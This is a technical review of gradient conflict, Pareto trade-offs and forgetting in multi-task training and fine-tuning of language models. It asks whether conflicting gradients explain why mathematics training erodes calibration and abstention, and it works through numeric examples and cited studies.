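Curvature can dominate even at small step sizes if the gradients are nearly perpendicular, or if the model is already close to a minimum of B's loss, where $g_B$ is close to zero. Near such a minimum, moving in any direction in which B's loss curves makes B worse. Over a whole training run, the total change in the weights, $\Delta$, replaces the single step $-\eta g_A$, so the curvature term becomes $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H_B \Delta$, which grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a skill the model had already learned well, even if the two tasks' gradients don't conflict at the start.

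Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients for tasks A and B are $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 2)$. Their inner product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$. To first order, a gradient step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers A's loss by 1 and raises B's by 0.1. If B's Hessian $H_B$ is twice the identity matrix, the curvature term adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 2 \times 10 = 0.1$, so B's loss rises by 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first-order term adds 0.01 to B's loss and the curvature term adds only 0.001.

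### Removing the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a way to remove the conflict, which they call PCGrad. When two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad subtracts from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B.$$

In the example, $g_A' = (3,1) + 0.2 \times (-1,2) = (2.8, 1.4)$. Its inner product with $g_B$ is zero, so a step along it no longer harms B to first order, and it still lowers A's loss by 0.98. But the curvature term only falls from 0.1 to 0.098, so about half of the original harm to B remains.

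In joint training, PCGrad corrects both gradients and adds the results. But conflict may do no harm there even without the correction. The plain sum of the two gradients is $(2, 3)$, and a step of 0.1 along it lowers A's loss by 0.9 and B's by 0.4. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict is harmless on its own. They attribute the harm to three conditions occurring together: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than you would estimate from the gradients alone.

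They prove that a PCGrad step does at least as well as a plain one under certain conditions, one of which is

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) \le -\frac{2\,\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|^2 + \|g_B\|^2}.$$

For gradients of equal size, the right side is −1, so they would have to point in exactly opposite directions to meet the condition. In the example, the cosine is −0.14 and the bound is −0.94, so the theorem does not apply. PCGrad might still help, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Yu and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning problems. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and works well only when it handles the tasks in random order. The dependence on random order suggests that removing the conflicting part is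 not always right.

### Pareto fronts

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) starts from the fact that one model is rarely the best at every task. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the losses of all such models form the Pareto front. Along the front, improving one task makes at least one other worse.

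Gradient methods search for a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction lowers every task's loss to first order. This is a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. Formally, some weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i = 0$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$'s loss. With two tasks, the gradients either point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a stationary model may not be optimal, because a gradient can be zero at a point that isn't a minimum.

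The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks, looks for the shortest vector of the form $\alpha g_A + (1-\alpha) g_B$. If its length is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and training stops. Otherwise, a small enough step against it lowers both losses. For two tasks,

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_B - g_A) \cdot g_B}{\|g_A - g_B\|^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, $\alpha = 6/17 \approx 0.35$, which gives the vector $(0.41, 1.65)$. The table compares the methods for a step of 0.1, ignoring curvature.

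| Update | Vector | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient alone | (3, 1) | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| A's gradient without the conflicting part | (2.8, 1.4) | −0.98 | 0 |
| Plain sum of both gradients | (2, 3) | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| PCGrad on both gradients | (2.1, 3.5) | −0.98 | −0.49 |
| MGDA | (0.41, 1.65) | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Every method except the first needs $g_B$, and therefore data from task B. MGDA also leads to only one of many possible trade-offs (*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, 2020), so a developer who wants a different balance needs another method.

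### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

The traditional approach is to train on a weighted sum of the losses, $w_A L_A + w_B L_B$, which is called scalarization. Sener and Koltun argued that this makes sense only when the tasks do not compete.

If both weights are positive, any model that minimizes the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a lower sum. If one weight is zero, a model that minimizes the sum may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.1 on A, but one has a loss of 0.2 on B and the other 0.9. Training on A alone could produce either model, whereas even a tiny positive weight on B would give the first a lower sum. Fine-tuning on a single task gives every other task a weight of zero, so the damage to those tasks may be avoidable without making the model worse at the trained task.

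Scalarization, which minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, can reach every point on the Pareto front if all the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Neural network losses are not convex, so it can miss some points. Suppose three models have losses on A and B of (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With equal weights that sum to 1, the two lopsided models score 0.5 and the balanced one scores 0.6. Changing the weights lowers the score of one lopsided model and leaves the balanced model at 0.6, so scalarization never selects the balanced one.

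Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when tasks compete in a simple network that predicts the answer to task $i$ as $x^\top W a_i$. All the tasks share the matrix $W$, and each has its own vector $a_i$. How much the tasks compete depends on the width $q$ of the shared layer. If $q$ is at least the number of tasks $k$, every task can reach its lowest possible training loss at once, and the Pareto front shrinks to a single point.

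With a narrower layer, the achievable losses form up to $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces. Where these surfaces meet, they can form a valley containing balanced Pareto-optimal models that scalarization cannot reach, whatever the weights. For $q = 1$, Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that scalarization reaches the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions correlate negatively. Three tasks fail this test if A's predictions correlate positively with B's and C's, but B's and C's correlate negatively. When the best predictions are random, the chance of passing falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

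An experiment tested the theory on three tasks from a robot-arm dataset, using a shared layer only one unit wide. Across 100,000 random weightings of the task losses, the solutions clustered near the corners and along some edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the rest. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) found balanced solutions in the middle.

That is an advantage, but Hu and colleagues proved their results only for linear networks at two extreme widths, $q = 1$ and $q = k - 1$. As a remedy, they also suggest keeping the weighted sum but picking at random between two trained models for each input. In the example with three models, tossing a coin between the two lopsided ones gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each task, lower than the balanced model's 0.6.

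### Do the specialized methods work better in practice?

Two studies from 2022 tested PCGrad, MGDA and similar optimizers against simpler training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared them with the simplest baseline, an unweighted sum of the losses, with standard precautions against overfitting such as dropout and early stopping. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA), street scenes (Cityscapes), and sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks. No specialized method consistently beat the unweighted sum.

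The specialized methods also take far longer to run. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods had looked better because they reduce overfitting. When they removed the other precautions against overfitting on CelebA, training on the plain sum of the losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks. They also prove that PCGrad only reweights the losses from step to step. In the worked example, its update of $(2.1, 3.5)$ equals $1.1 g_A + 1.2 g_B$. The CelebA accuracy comparison used three runs per method, so it could have missed a small advantage for the specialized methods.

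Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared multi-task optimization methods with a range of weighted sums of the task losses. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, and kept the models small so that the languages would interfere more. For each pair of languages, they traced a trade-off front by training 54 models, using nine shares of French data and six learning rates. For French with Chinese and French with German, the results of models trained with PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods all fell on this front. In most runs, the weights that these methods assigned to the tasks barely changed during training.

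Pairing French with Romanian gave a different result. The French data contained 40.9 million sentence pairs and the Romanian data only 610,000. Across the best weightings, lowering the training loss on one language still raised it on the other, but on test data one weighting, with sampling rates of roughly 30% and 70%, did best on both languages. The specialized methods used nearly equal weights and did clearly worse. Tasks can therefore trade off in training loss without trading off in performance on new examples.

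Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains in earlier papers to poor tuning. In one test, the choice of a coarse learning-rate grid changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own runs, the weighted sum had a test error of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%. These errors would have been 0.3 to 0.5 points lower if measured on the validation data used to choose settings, a difference at least as large as the gap between the methods.

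The two studies disagree about whether task weights matter. On Cityscapes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the labelling task a weight below 0.2, whereas Kurin and colleagues did well with equal weights. But Kurin and colleagues chose the checkpoint separately for each measure, which can hide a trade-off because no single checkpoint has to do well on everything.

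These findings are compatible with the theory of Hu and colleagues, who proved that some balanced solutions cannot be reached by any weighted sum of the task losses, but did not prove that a realistic network needs those solutions. In the translation experiments, the specialized methods found no better trade-offs between tasks than weighted sums had already found. Hu and colleagues call those results valuable and want a theory that explains why weighted sums work so well in deep networks.

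### Does conflict predict negative transfer?

If gradient conflict caused most negative transfer, tasks whose gradients conflict more should perform worse. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested this on image and language tasks in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*

One study compared models trained on several tasks with models trained on one, when both had the same training loss on a task they shared. In one setting, the main task was classifying pictures of clothing. Adding a second task with more such pictures improved accuracy on new pictures, while adding one with randomly shuffled labels reduced it. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, so the harm can't be due to a failure to finish minimizing the loss.

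Other properties of the training run were no better explanations. One candidate was sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises around the final weights, which researchers often link to poor results on new data. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, joint training led to sharper solutions both for the tasks it helped and for those it harmed. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on fruits and vegetables and rose by 3.9 points on large herbivores.

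Mueller and colleagues tested conflict directly by training each of three CIFAR-100 tasks alongside different sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine similarity between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient, with lower similarity meaning more conflict. More conflict was associated with sharper solutions and noisier gradients, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was classifying fish, the set of other tasks that produced the most conflict also produced the best accuracy.

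However, low similarity can reflect a larger number of tasks rather than opposing gradients. If all the gradients were perpendicular and equally large, the cosine between one of them and the sum of all $K$ would be $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20. If extra tasks tend to help, that benefit could mask harm from real conflict. The result also rests on only three target tasks.

The Taylor expansion is ordinary calculus and still holds, but the results suggest that conflict between tasks in individual training steps is a poor predictor of final accuracy when every task has its own training data. A task without its own data lacks that protection, and none of these experiments included such a task.

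### Limited capacity and unequal data

Limited capacity can cause harm between tasks. In Hu and colleagues' linear networks, the trade-off disappears once the shared layer is wide enough. Xin and colleagues found a milder effect of capacity in translation. Making their model up to four times deeper, which raised its size from 120 to 187 million parameters, improved the whole trade-off front. The largest model trained at 5.5 steps per second, slightly faster than the smallest did with MGDA, so a larger model was a better use of extra computation than MGDA.

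Unequal amounts of data across tasks can cause harm even when the gradients do not conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained small networks to predict three properties of alloys from their composition. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity but only 800 of hardness and 840 of whether an alloy forms a glass. A network trained on hardness alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.832, meaning it explained about 83% of the variation. Standard joint training on all three properties reduced this to 0.724.

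Yet the gradients for resistivity and hardness were almost exactly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.0002. The abstract's figure of gradients "misaligned by 66–75°" comes from idealized formulas for the two properties, not from the network. Angles below 90° would also mean that the gradients point partly in the same direction.

Kang then repeated the joint training with less resistivity data.

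| Resistivity samples | Ratio to hardness samples | $R^2$ for hardness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 to 1 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 6.25 to 1 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 to 1 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 31 to 1 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 65 to 1 | 0.668 |

The two properties were the same in every row, so the quantity of data accounts for most of the harm. Some extra resistivity data may even have helped. With the full dataset, about 62% of randomly drawn batches of 32 contain no hardness example. Those updates effectively leave hardness untrained, and the weights can drift in ways that the occasional hardness example must then undo. When gradients are perpendicular, the first-order term averages to almost zero, but the curvature term does not.

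Kang also blames the shared features, arguing that a network shaped by resistivity learns the wrong kind of formula for hardness. Another experiment in the study contradicts this. Kang trained the shared layers on resistivity alone, froze them, and then trained only a small output network on hardness. This gave an $R^2$ of 0.860, far better than joint training on the full data and close to the 0.868 of a network trained from scratch on hardness. Features learned from resistivity were therefore good enough for hardness, and the network had enough capacity. The problem was how joint training balanced the two tasks. The score for hardness alone was 0.868 here but 0.832 in the main comparison, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

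In a version with milder task weights, PCGrad raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855, while the resistivity score fell from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang takes this as proof that conflict caused the damage. But PCGrad also reweights the tasks, adding the most weight to the one with the smaller gradient. If the cosine in some batch is −0.03 and the resistivity gradient is 50 times as large as the hardness gradient, PCGrad multiplies the weight on hardness by $1 + 0.03 \times 50 = 2.5$. PCGrad could therefore have helped mainly by correcting the imbalance in gradient size.

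### Evidence from language models

Later work on larger models mostly supports the sceptics about gradient surgery, but not the idea that fixed weights are good enough. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to a billion parameters from scratch on several languages or several kinds of English text. Gradients rarely conflicted, and PCGrad did about as well as simply mixing the data. A method that adjusted the mixture during training did better than fixed mixtures. With English and Hindi, it improved average accuracy on later tests by 7.1% and reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times as fast.

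Li and colleagues explain the gain with a small example in which the best mixture depends on the size and noise of each task's gradient, which both change during training. They compared their method with only a few fixed mixtures, not a full sweep like the translation study's, so a better fixed mixture might have narrowed the gap.

Imbalance also arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train an existing language model further. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that larger gradients tended to accompany larger learning gains within a task, but that tasks with larger gradients did not tend to gain more than other tasks. A task can therefore dominate the model's updates without having more to gain from them.

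Researchers still disagree about the main cause of negative transfer. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) describes conflicting gradients as a main cause and builds its method on that view. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums of the task losses matched or beat specialized methods, and it treats finding good weights efficiently as the main unsolved problem.

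*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports the experiment closest to targeted fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three language models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on one task and tested them on a very different one, such as translation after sentiment analysis. They used an attribution method to identify the components of the network that mattered for each task. The more these components overlapped, the more performance on the second task fell. Repeating the fine-tuning with the shared components frozen prevented part of the loss. The overlap was therefore a cause of the damage, but some of the damage must have come from changes to components that the method had not identified as shared.

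## Do conflicting gradients explain the damage?

In most multi-task research, models train on several tasks together, so training can correct harm to one task as it arises. Targeted fine-tuning lacks this correction because a model trained only on mathematics receives no gradient for factual questions, and nothing in the process detects that it has stopped declining them. This damage more closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, which researchers study by training models on one task after another.

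*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference between mixing datasets and training on them in sequence. The study used SFT to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. Mixing the four datasets raised accuracy on every task by 1.0 to 4.0 points, while training on them in sequence lowered it on every task, with logic falling from 31% to 9%. Logic came last in the sequence, so forgetting the logic data can't explain its drop. The earlier stages must have left the model worse at learning the puzzles or at answering them.

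### Harm that starts without conflict

As the Taylor expansion in the previous section showed, curvature does the harm when a model is already close to the best it can do on task B. Calibration gives a simple example. Suppose one number $s$ multiplies all of a model's logits, and every question has logits of 2, 1 and 0 when $s = 1$. The options then get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. On task B, each option is correct exactly that often, so the model is perfectly calibrated there. On task A, the top option is correct 95% of the time and the second option is correct otherwise. The slope of either task's loss is

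$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_j p_j z_j - \mathbb{E}[z_y],$$

where $z_j$ is the unscaled logit of option $j$ and $z_y$ that of the correct option. At $s = 1$, the slope is −0.37 for A and zero for B, so the gradients do not conflict. Training on A nevertheless pushes $s$ up until the confidence matches A's accuracy.

| Training | Final scale | Confidence | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
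| None | 1 | 0.67 | 95% | 67% |
| A and B in equal parts | 1.6 | 0.80 | 95% | 67% |
| A alone | 3 | 0.95 | 95% | 67% |

Accuracy on B stays the same throughout, but after training on A alone, the model is overconfident on B by 28 points. Including B in the training would have more than halved that overconfidence.

In this example, B's slope turns positive as soon as $s$ passes 1, so the two gradients conflict from then on. More generally, for any pair of tasks under plain gradient descent with very small steps, B's loss changes at a rate of exactly $-g_A \cdot g_B$, so it can rise only while the inner product is negative. Finding conflict halfway through training therefore shows only that B is getting worse. Conflict helps explain the damage if we can use it to predict in advance which abilities will suffer, or if removing it prevents the damage.

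In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) work out the curvature argument for safety guardrails, such as refusing harmful requests. They describe each skill by a set of ideal responses and assume the starting model matches these exactly. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights then degrades the skill by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the model's output on that skill. If only a few directions matter, a random update to billions of weights will almost entirely miss them, which is why many people expected unrelated fine-tuning to be safe.

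Their theory gives a reason why real updates don't miss. Even if the first steps are perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path towards them. The drift starts at zero speed and accelerates, so after training time $t$ it has covered a distance of at least order $\gamma t^2$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending. The cost grows with the square of that distance:

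$$\lambda(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. At that rate, twice as much training does 16 times as much damage. The law covers only early training, and it needs $\gamma$ to be above zero for the tasks in question.

Abstention could have the same geometry, but the assumption that models start near the optimum is doubtful. GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 before post-training suggests that some base models do start near the optimum for calibration on exam questions. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before its mathematics training. When a model starts that far from the optimum, the change in abstention has a first-order term, so training can improve or worsen abstention depending on what the training contains.

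### Why reinforcement learning disturbs other tasks less

Zhu, Jin and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on each domain separately, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and tested each resulting model on all four domains. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the three domains each model wasn't trained on, calculated from their results.

| Trained on | Change elsewhere after SFT (points) | Change elsewhere after GRPO (points) |
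|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −8.5 | +3.4 |
| Science | −11.0 | +0.7 |
| Logic | −1.1 | +3.0 |
| Code | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Average | −5.1 | +2.3 |

Nearly all of the drop in performance from SFT came from training on mathematics and science, and most of it was on the logic puzzles. SFT on code did no harm on average.

SFT and GRPO differed far more in how they changed the weights than in accuracy. The SFT updates had an average length of 7.4, compared with 0.03 for GRPO. The cosine similarity between the updates for two tasks was about 0.1 or more with SFT and about 0.00001 with GRPO. The GRPO value is roughly what two random directions would give in a model of this size. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods used partly different data and the SFT learning rate was about three times the GRPO rate.

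Zhu, Jin and colleagues trace the gap to the way GRPO weights its samples. For each problem, the model writes $G$ responses. Let $S_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $k$, and $\hat{A}_k$ its reward after subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. These values add up to zero, so whatever the $S_k$ have in common cancels:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \hat{A}_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \hat{A}_k (S_k - \bar{S}),$$

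where $\bar{S}$ is the average of the $S_k$. Suppose a model has three weights and writes one right and one wrong response to each problem. On task A their gradients are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and on task B they are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The 10 stands for what all the responses share, such as being written in English. SFT on the right responses uses (10, 1, 0) for A and (10, 0, 1) for B, which have an inner product of 100. In GRPO the right response counts +1 and the wrong one −1, which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with an inner product of zero.

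The paper proves that, in general, the inner product between two tasks' gradients under SFT can't exceed the product of the gradients' sizes. Under GRPO, the limit is the product of how much the responses to a single problem differ in each task. The measured size under SFT was about 7.1, and the measured difference under GRPO was about 0.01. A similar result holds for PPO, the algorithm used in the "hallucination tax" experiments, but the cancellation is over a whole batch and is probably weaker.

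The derivation explains the small overlap between RL updates well, but it explains the damage from SFT less well, because the paper counts similarity of either sign as interference. In the example above, the inner product of 100 is positive, so an SFT step on A would *lower* B's loss. The paper reports that SFT updates for mathematics and code pointed in opposite directions, yet training on either one lowered the other's score by less than three points, while training on science lowered the logic score by 21.

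In reinforcement learning, GRPO on mathematics raised science accuracy by 7.6 points, more than half of the 13.6 points gained from GRPO on science, although the two weight updates were almost perpendicular. A very small weight change can therefore have a large effect on a task even when its direction is unrelated to the update from training on that task. Here the effect was to improve science accuracy, but the angle between the updates doesn't guarantee that the effect on abstention will also be good.

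The researchers found better evidence for interference when they added together updates they had trained separately. In full-parameter training of the 1.5B model, the sum of four SFT updates kept only 65% of the single-task models' performance, compared with 94% for GRPO. Even RL updates interfered with each other for some tasks. Merging a model trained on puzzle games such as Sudoku with the mathematics model lowered performance by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games.

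### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the same advantage of RL through the model's outputs instead of its weights. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO, and tracked its average performance on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting.

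The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers *on the new task* had moved from those of the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. In a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could train every variant to the end, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network.

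RL keeps the divergence low because it trains on the model's own responses, favouring the ones that earn a reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and writes "I don't know" the remaining 20%. Of all the distributions that always earn the reward, the closest to the original keeps the two methods in their original proportion, 60% to 40%. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$. SFT on a dataset that contains only the second method would push the model toward a distribution with a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest distribution that always earns the reward.

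Their other experiments support this account. SFT on responses from an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL did. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

Two findings also count against parts of the explanation by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. First, an algorithm that sampled from the model but gave wrong answers a weight of zero behaved much like GRPO, even though its weights did not cancel. Low forgetting therefore doesn't require cancellation. Second, the sparse RL updates that Zhu, Jin and colleagues count among the causes came from the number format, bfloat16, whose low precision means many small changes are lost to rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained at higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was identical.

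For abstention, the example with the two methods matters more than the correlation. The solution closest to the starting model keeps the mix of methods but removes "I don't know" completely, because that response never earns a reward. RL can therefore train a model to stop abstaining even when it stays as close to the starting model as the reward allows.

### Which questions does a model forget?

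*RL's Razor* predicts how much a model forgets in total. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient conflict predicts which questions a model forgets. They gave five small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models multiple-choice questions from four sets, including MMLU and medical exams. They then trained each model on the questions it got wrong and used the ones it got right to test for forgetting.

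For each question the model had got right, they took the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the training questions. A negative value means conflict. Among the questions with negative values, they compared the third with the strongest conflict and the third with the weakest. (The paper labels the strongly conflicting group "Sim", which is easy to misread.)

Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the strongly conflicting MMLU questions and 1.4% of the weakly conflicting ones. The strongly conflicting group had the higher forgetting rate in all 20 combinations of model and question set, though for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

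Yang and colleagues then froze each weight whose gradient for the training questions differed in sign from its gradient for the questions to be preserved. The models learned at least about as much as before and forgot none of the preserved questions. Forgetting also fell on questions that were not used to choose which weights to freeze, from 26.0% to 10.9% for MMLU and from 50.4% to 11.6% for the medical questions. LoRA, by contrast, gave hardly any protection once the models had learned as much as they did with ordinary fine-tuning.

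The intervention is good evidence that conflict causes forgetting within a question set. The correlation alone is weaker evidence, because an inner product depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A question the model barely gets right has a large gradient, and a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. Such questions would tend to fall in the strongly conflicting group even if their gradients pointed no more directly against the training gradient than those of other questions. Using cosine similarity would have separated the effect of direction from that of size.

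The way the study splits the questions may also create conflict. If a model picks A too often, the questions it gets right will include too many whose answer is A, and the questions it gets wrong will include too few. Training on the wrong ones teaches it to pick A less, which hurts its performance on the questions set aside to test forgetting. Training a model on mathematics and then testing it on history is a different case, which the study doesn't cover.

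### Where in the network conflict concentrates

Yang and colleagues found opposite signs at 47% to 76% of the weights. For the 7B model, the share was always close to half, about what two unrelated gradients would give by chance, so the count alone is weak evidence of conflict. Opposite signs are common even between versions of the same task. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained models on several paraphrases of each instruction. At 57% of the trainable weights, mostly in the early layers, at least two paraphrases gave gradients with opposite signs. Yet the full gradients had a clearly positive cosine similarity. Averaging them reduced their size by about a fifth, and the paraphrases still mostly helped one another.

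Conflict between languages is also concentrated in particular layers, often the early or late ones. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight languages at once. For each layer, they counted the training steps on which at least one pair of languages had gradients with negative cosine similarity. This criterion is loose because eight languages form 28 pairs. If each pair conflicted independently on 5% of steps, at least one pair would conflict on 76% of steps.

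Resolving the conflicts separately within small blocks of weights improved average accuracy on the trained languages by 1.6 to 2.9 points over ordinary SFT, and by 0.8 to 1.8 points over SFT with balanced sampling of the languages. But the amount of conflict did not predict which model ordinary SFT would harm. Ordinary SFT raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 38.8% to 44.0% despite severe conflicts throughout, but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 68.4% to 67.6% even though its gradients mostly agreed. Qwen had less room to improve, which may fully explain the difference.

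Both studies computed gradients for everything they trained on. They identify the layers where gradients conflict between paraphrases and between languages, but the layers where mathematics training conflicts with the model's tendency to decline to answer could be different.

### Abstention does not follow the same ranking

None of these experiments measured calibration or abstention, but their ranking of training methods by harm to accuracy can still be used to test the explanation. If interference between tasks caused the loss of abstention, SFT should harm abstention the most and RL the least, as they do for accuracy.

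The evidence on abstention does not follow that order. In the Tülu 3 series, the RL stage lowered abstention recall after SFT and DPO had mostly raised it. SFT on reasoning traces also seems to have removed abstention, but those traces came from models that almost always answer. In each case, the behavior that training rewarded or demonstrated predicts the outcome better than the choice between SFT and RL does.

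The experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song is the hardest to explain by conflicting gradients, because making a tenth of the mathematics problems unanswerable was enough to reverse the loss of refusals on factual questions.

The conflict explanation could still hold if RL gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of other tasks but point directly against abstention. They probably do, and by the identity given earlier they must at some point in any run that lowers abstention gradually. But this conflict would come from what is called transfer in multi-task learning. The reward makes "I don't know" less likely on mathematics problems, and the same change to the weights also makes it less likely on other questions. This transfer is harmful only because the developer did not want the behaviour that transferred.

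Methods designed to limit interference should then do little to preserve abstention unless they use examples of abstention. Yang and colleagues froze conflicting weights, for example, but this protects only abilities for which the developer supplies data.

For calibration after SFT, interference remains a better candidate, though perhaps not as conflict between tasks. In the example with the scale $s$, any task on which the model is more accurate than it is confident pushes $s$ up. The gradients from several such tasks would agree and still make the model overconfident on a harder task. Raising $s$ would leave accuracy unchanged, which could partly explain why the forgetting-prevention methods that Shihab and colleagues tested protected accuracy much better than coverage.

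The comparison is weaker because the evidence that RL preserves accuracy on unrelated subjects and the evidence that it reduces abstention come from different runs, none of which measured both. A single run would probably show both effects, since the runs used similar algorithms and similar Qwen models, but this still needs to be tested.

### The missing measurement

The direct test would compute the inner product between the gradient of the fine-tuning task and the gradient of a calibration or abstention objective on a task not used in fine-tuning, but no such measurement seems to have been published. The closest published work is *Grad Detect* (2026), which uses gradients to detect hallucinations. In all four models it tested, responses that declined to answer had gradients clearly distinct from those of other responses, and the separation was wider than that between correct and incorrect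 answers. This suggests that abstention has a recognizable direction in weight space. However, the plots showing this separation come from linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the projection that best separates the groups, and the study did not compare these gradients with those of a fine-tuning task.

The missing experiment needs an uncertainty objective with a gradient. ECE is unsuitable because answers jump between bins, but the Brier score works for calibration. For abstention, one could use

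$$U(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \in N}\log p_\theta(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in K}\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $N$ is a set of unanswerable factual questions and $K$ a set of questions on the same subjects that the model could answer before training. The second term stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything. Researchers would save the weights $\theta_t$ often during fine-tuning on mathematics and calculate

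$$\nabla U(\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

at each step. A positive value means that the step makes abstention worse. Using the actual change in the weights, not the raw gradient, takes account of optimizers that rescale it.

With small enough steps, these values add up to the total change in $U$ whatever the cause, so their sum doesn't identify it, but their timing could help. If the harm appears in the first steps and continues at a similar rate, ordinary first-order conflict explains it. If the values start near zero and grow, curvature is the better explanation. Repeating the calculation with the second term alone would show whether knowledge and abstention decline together.

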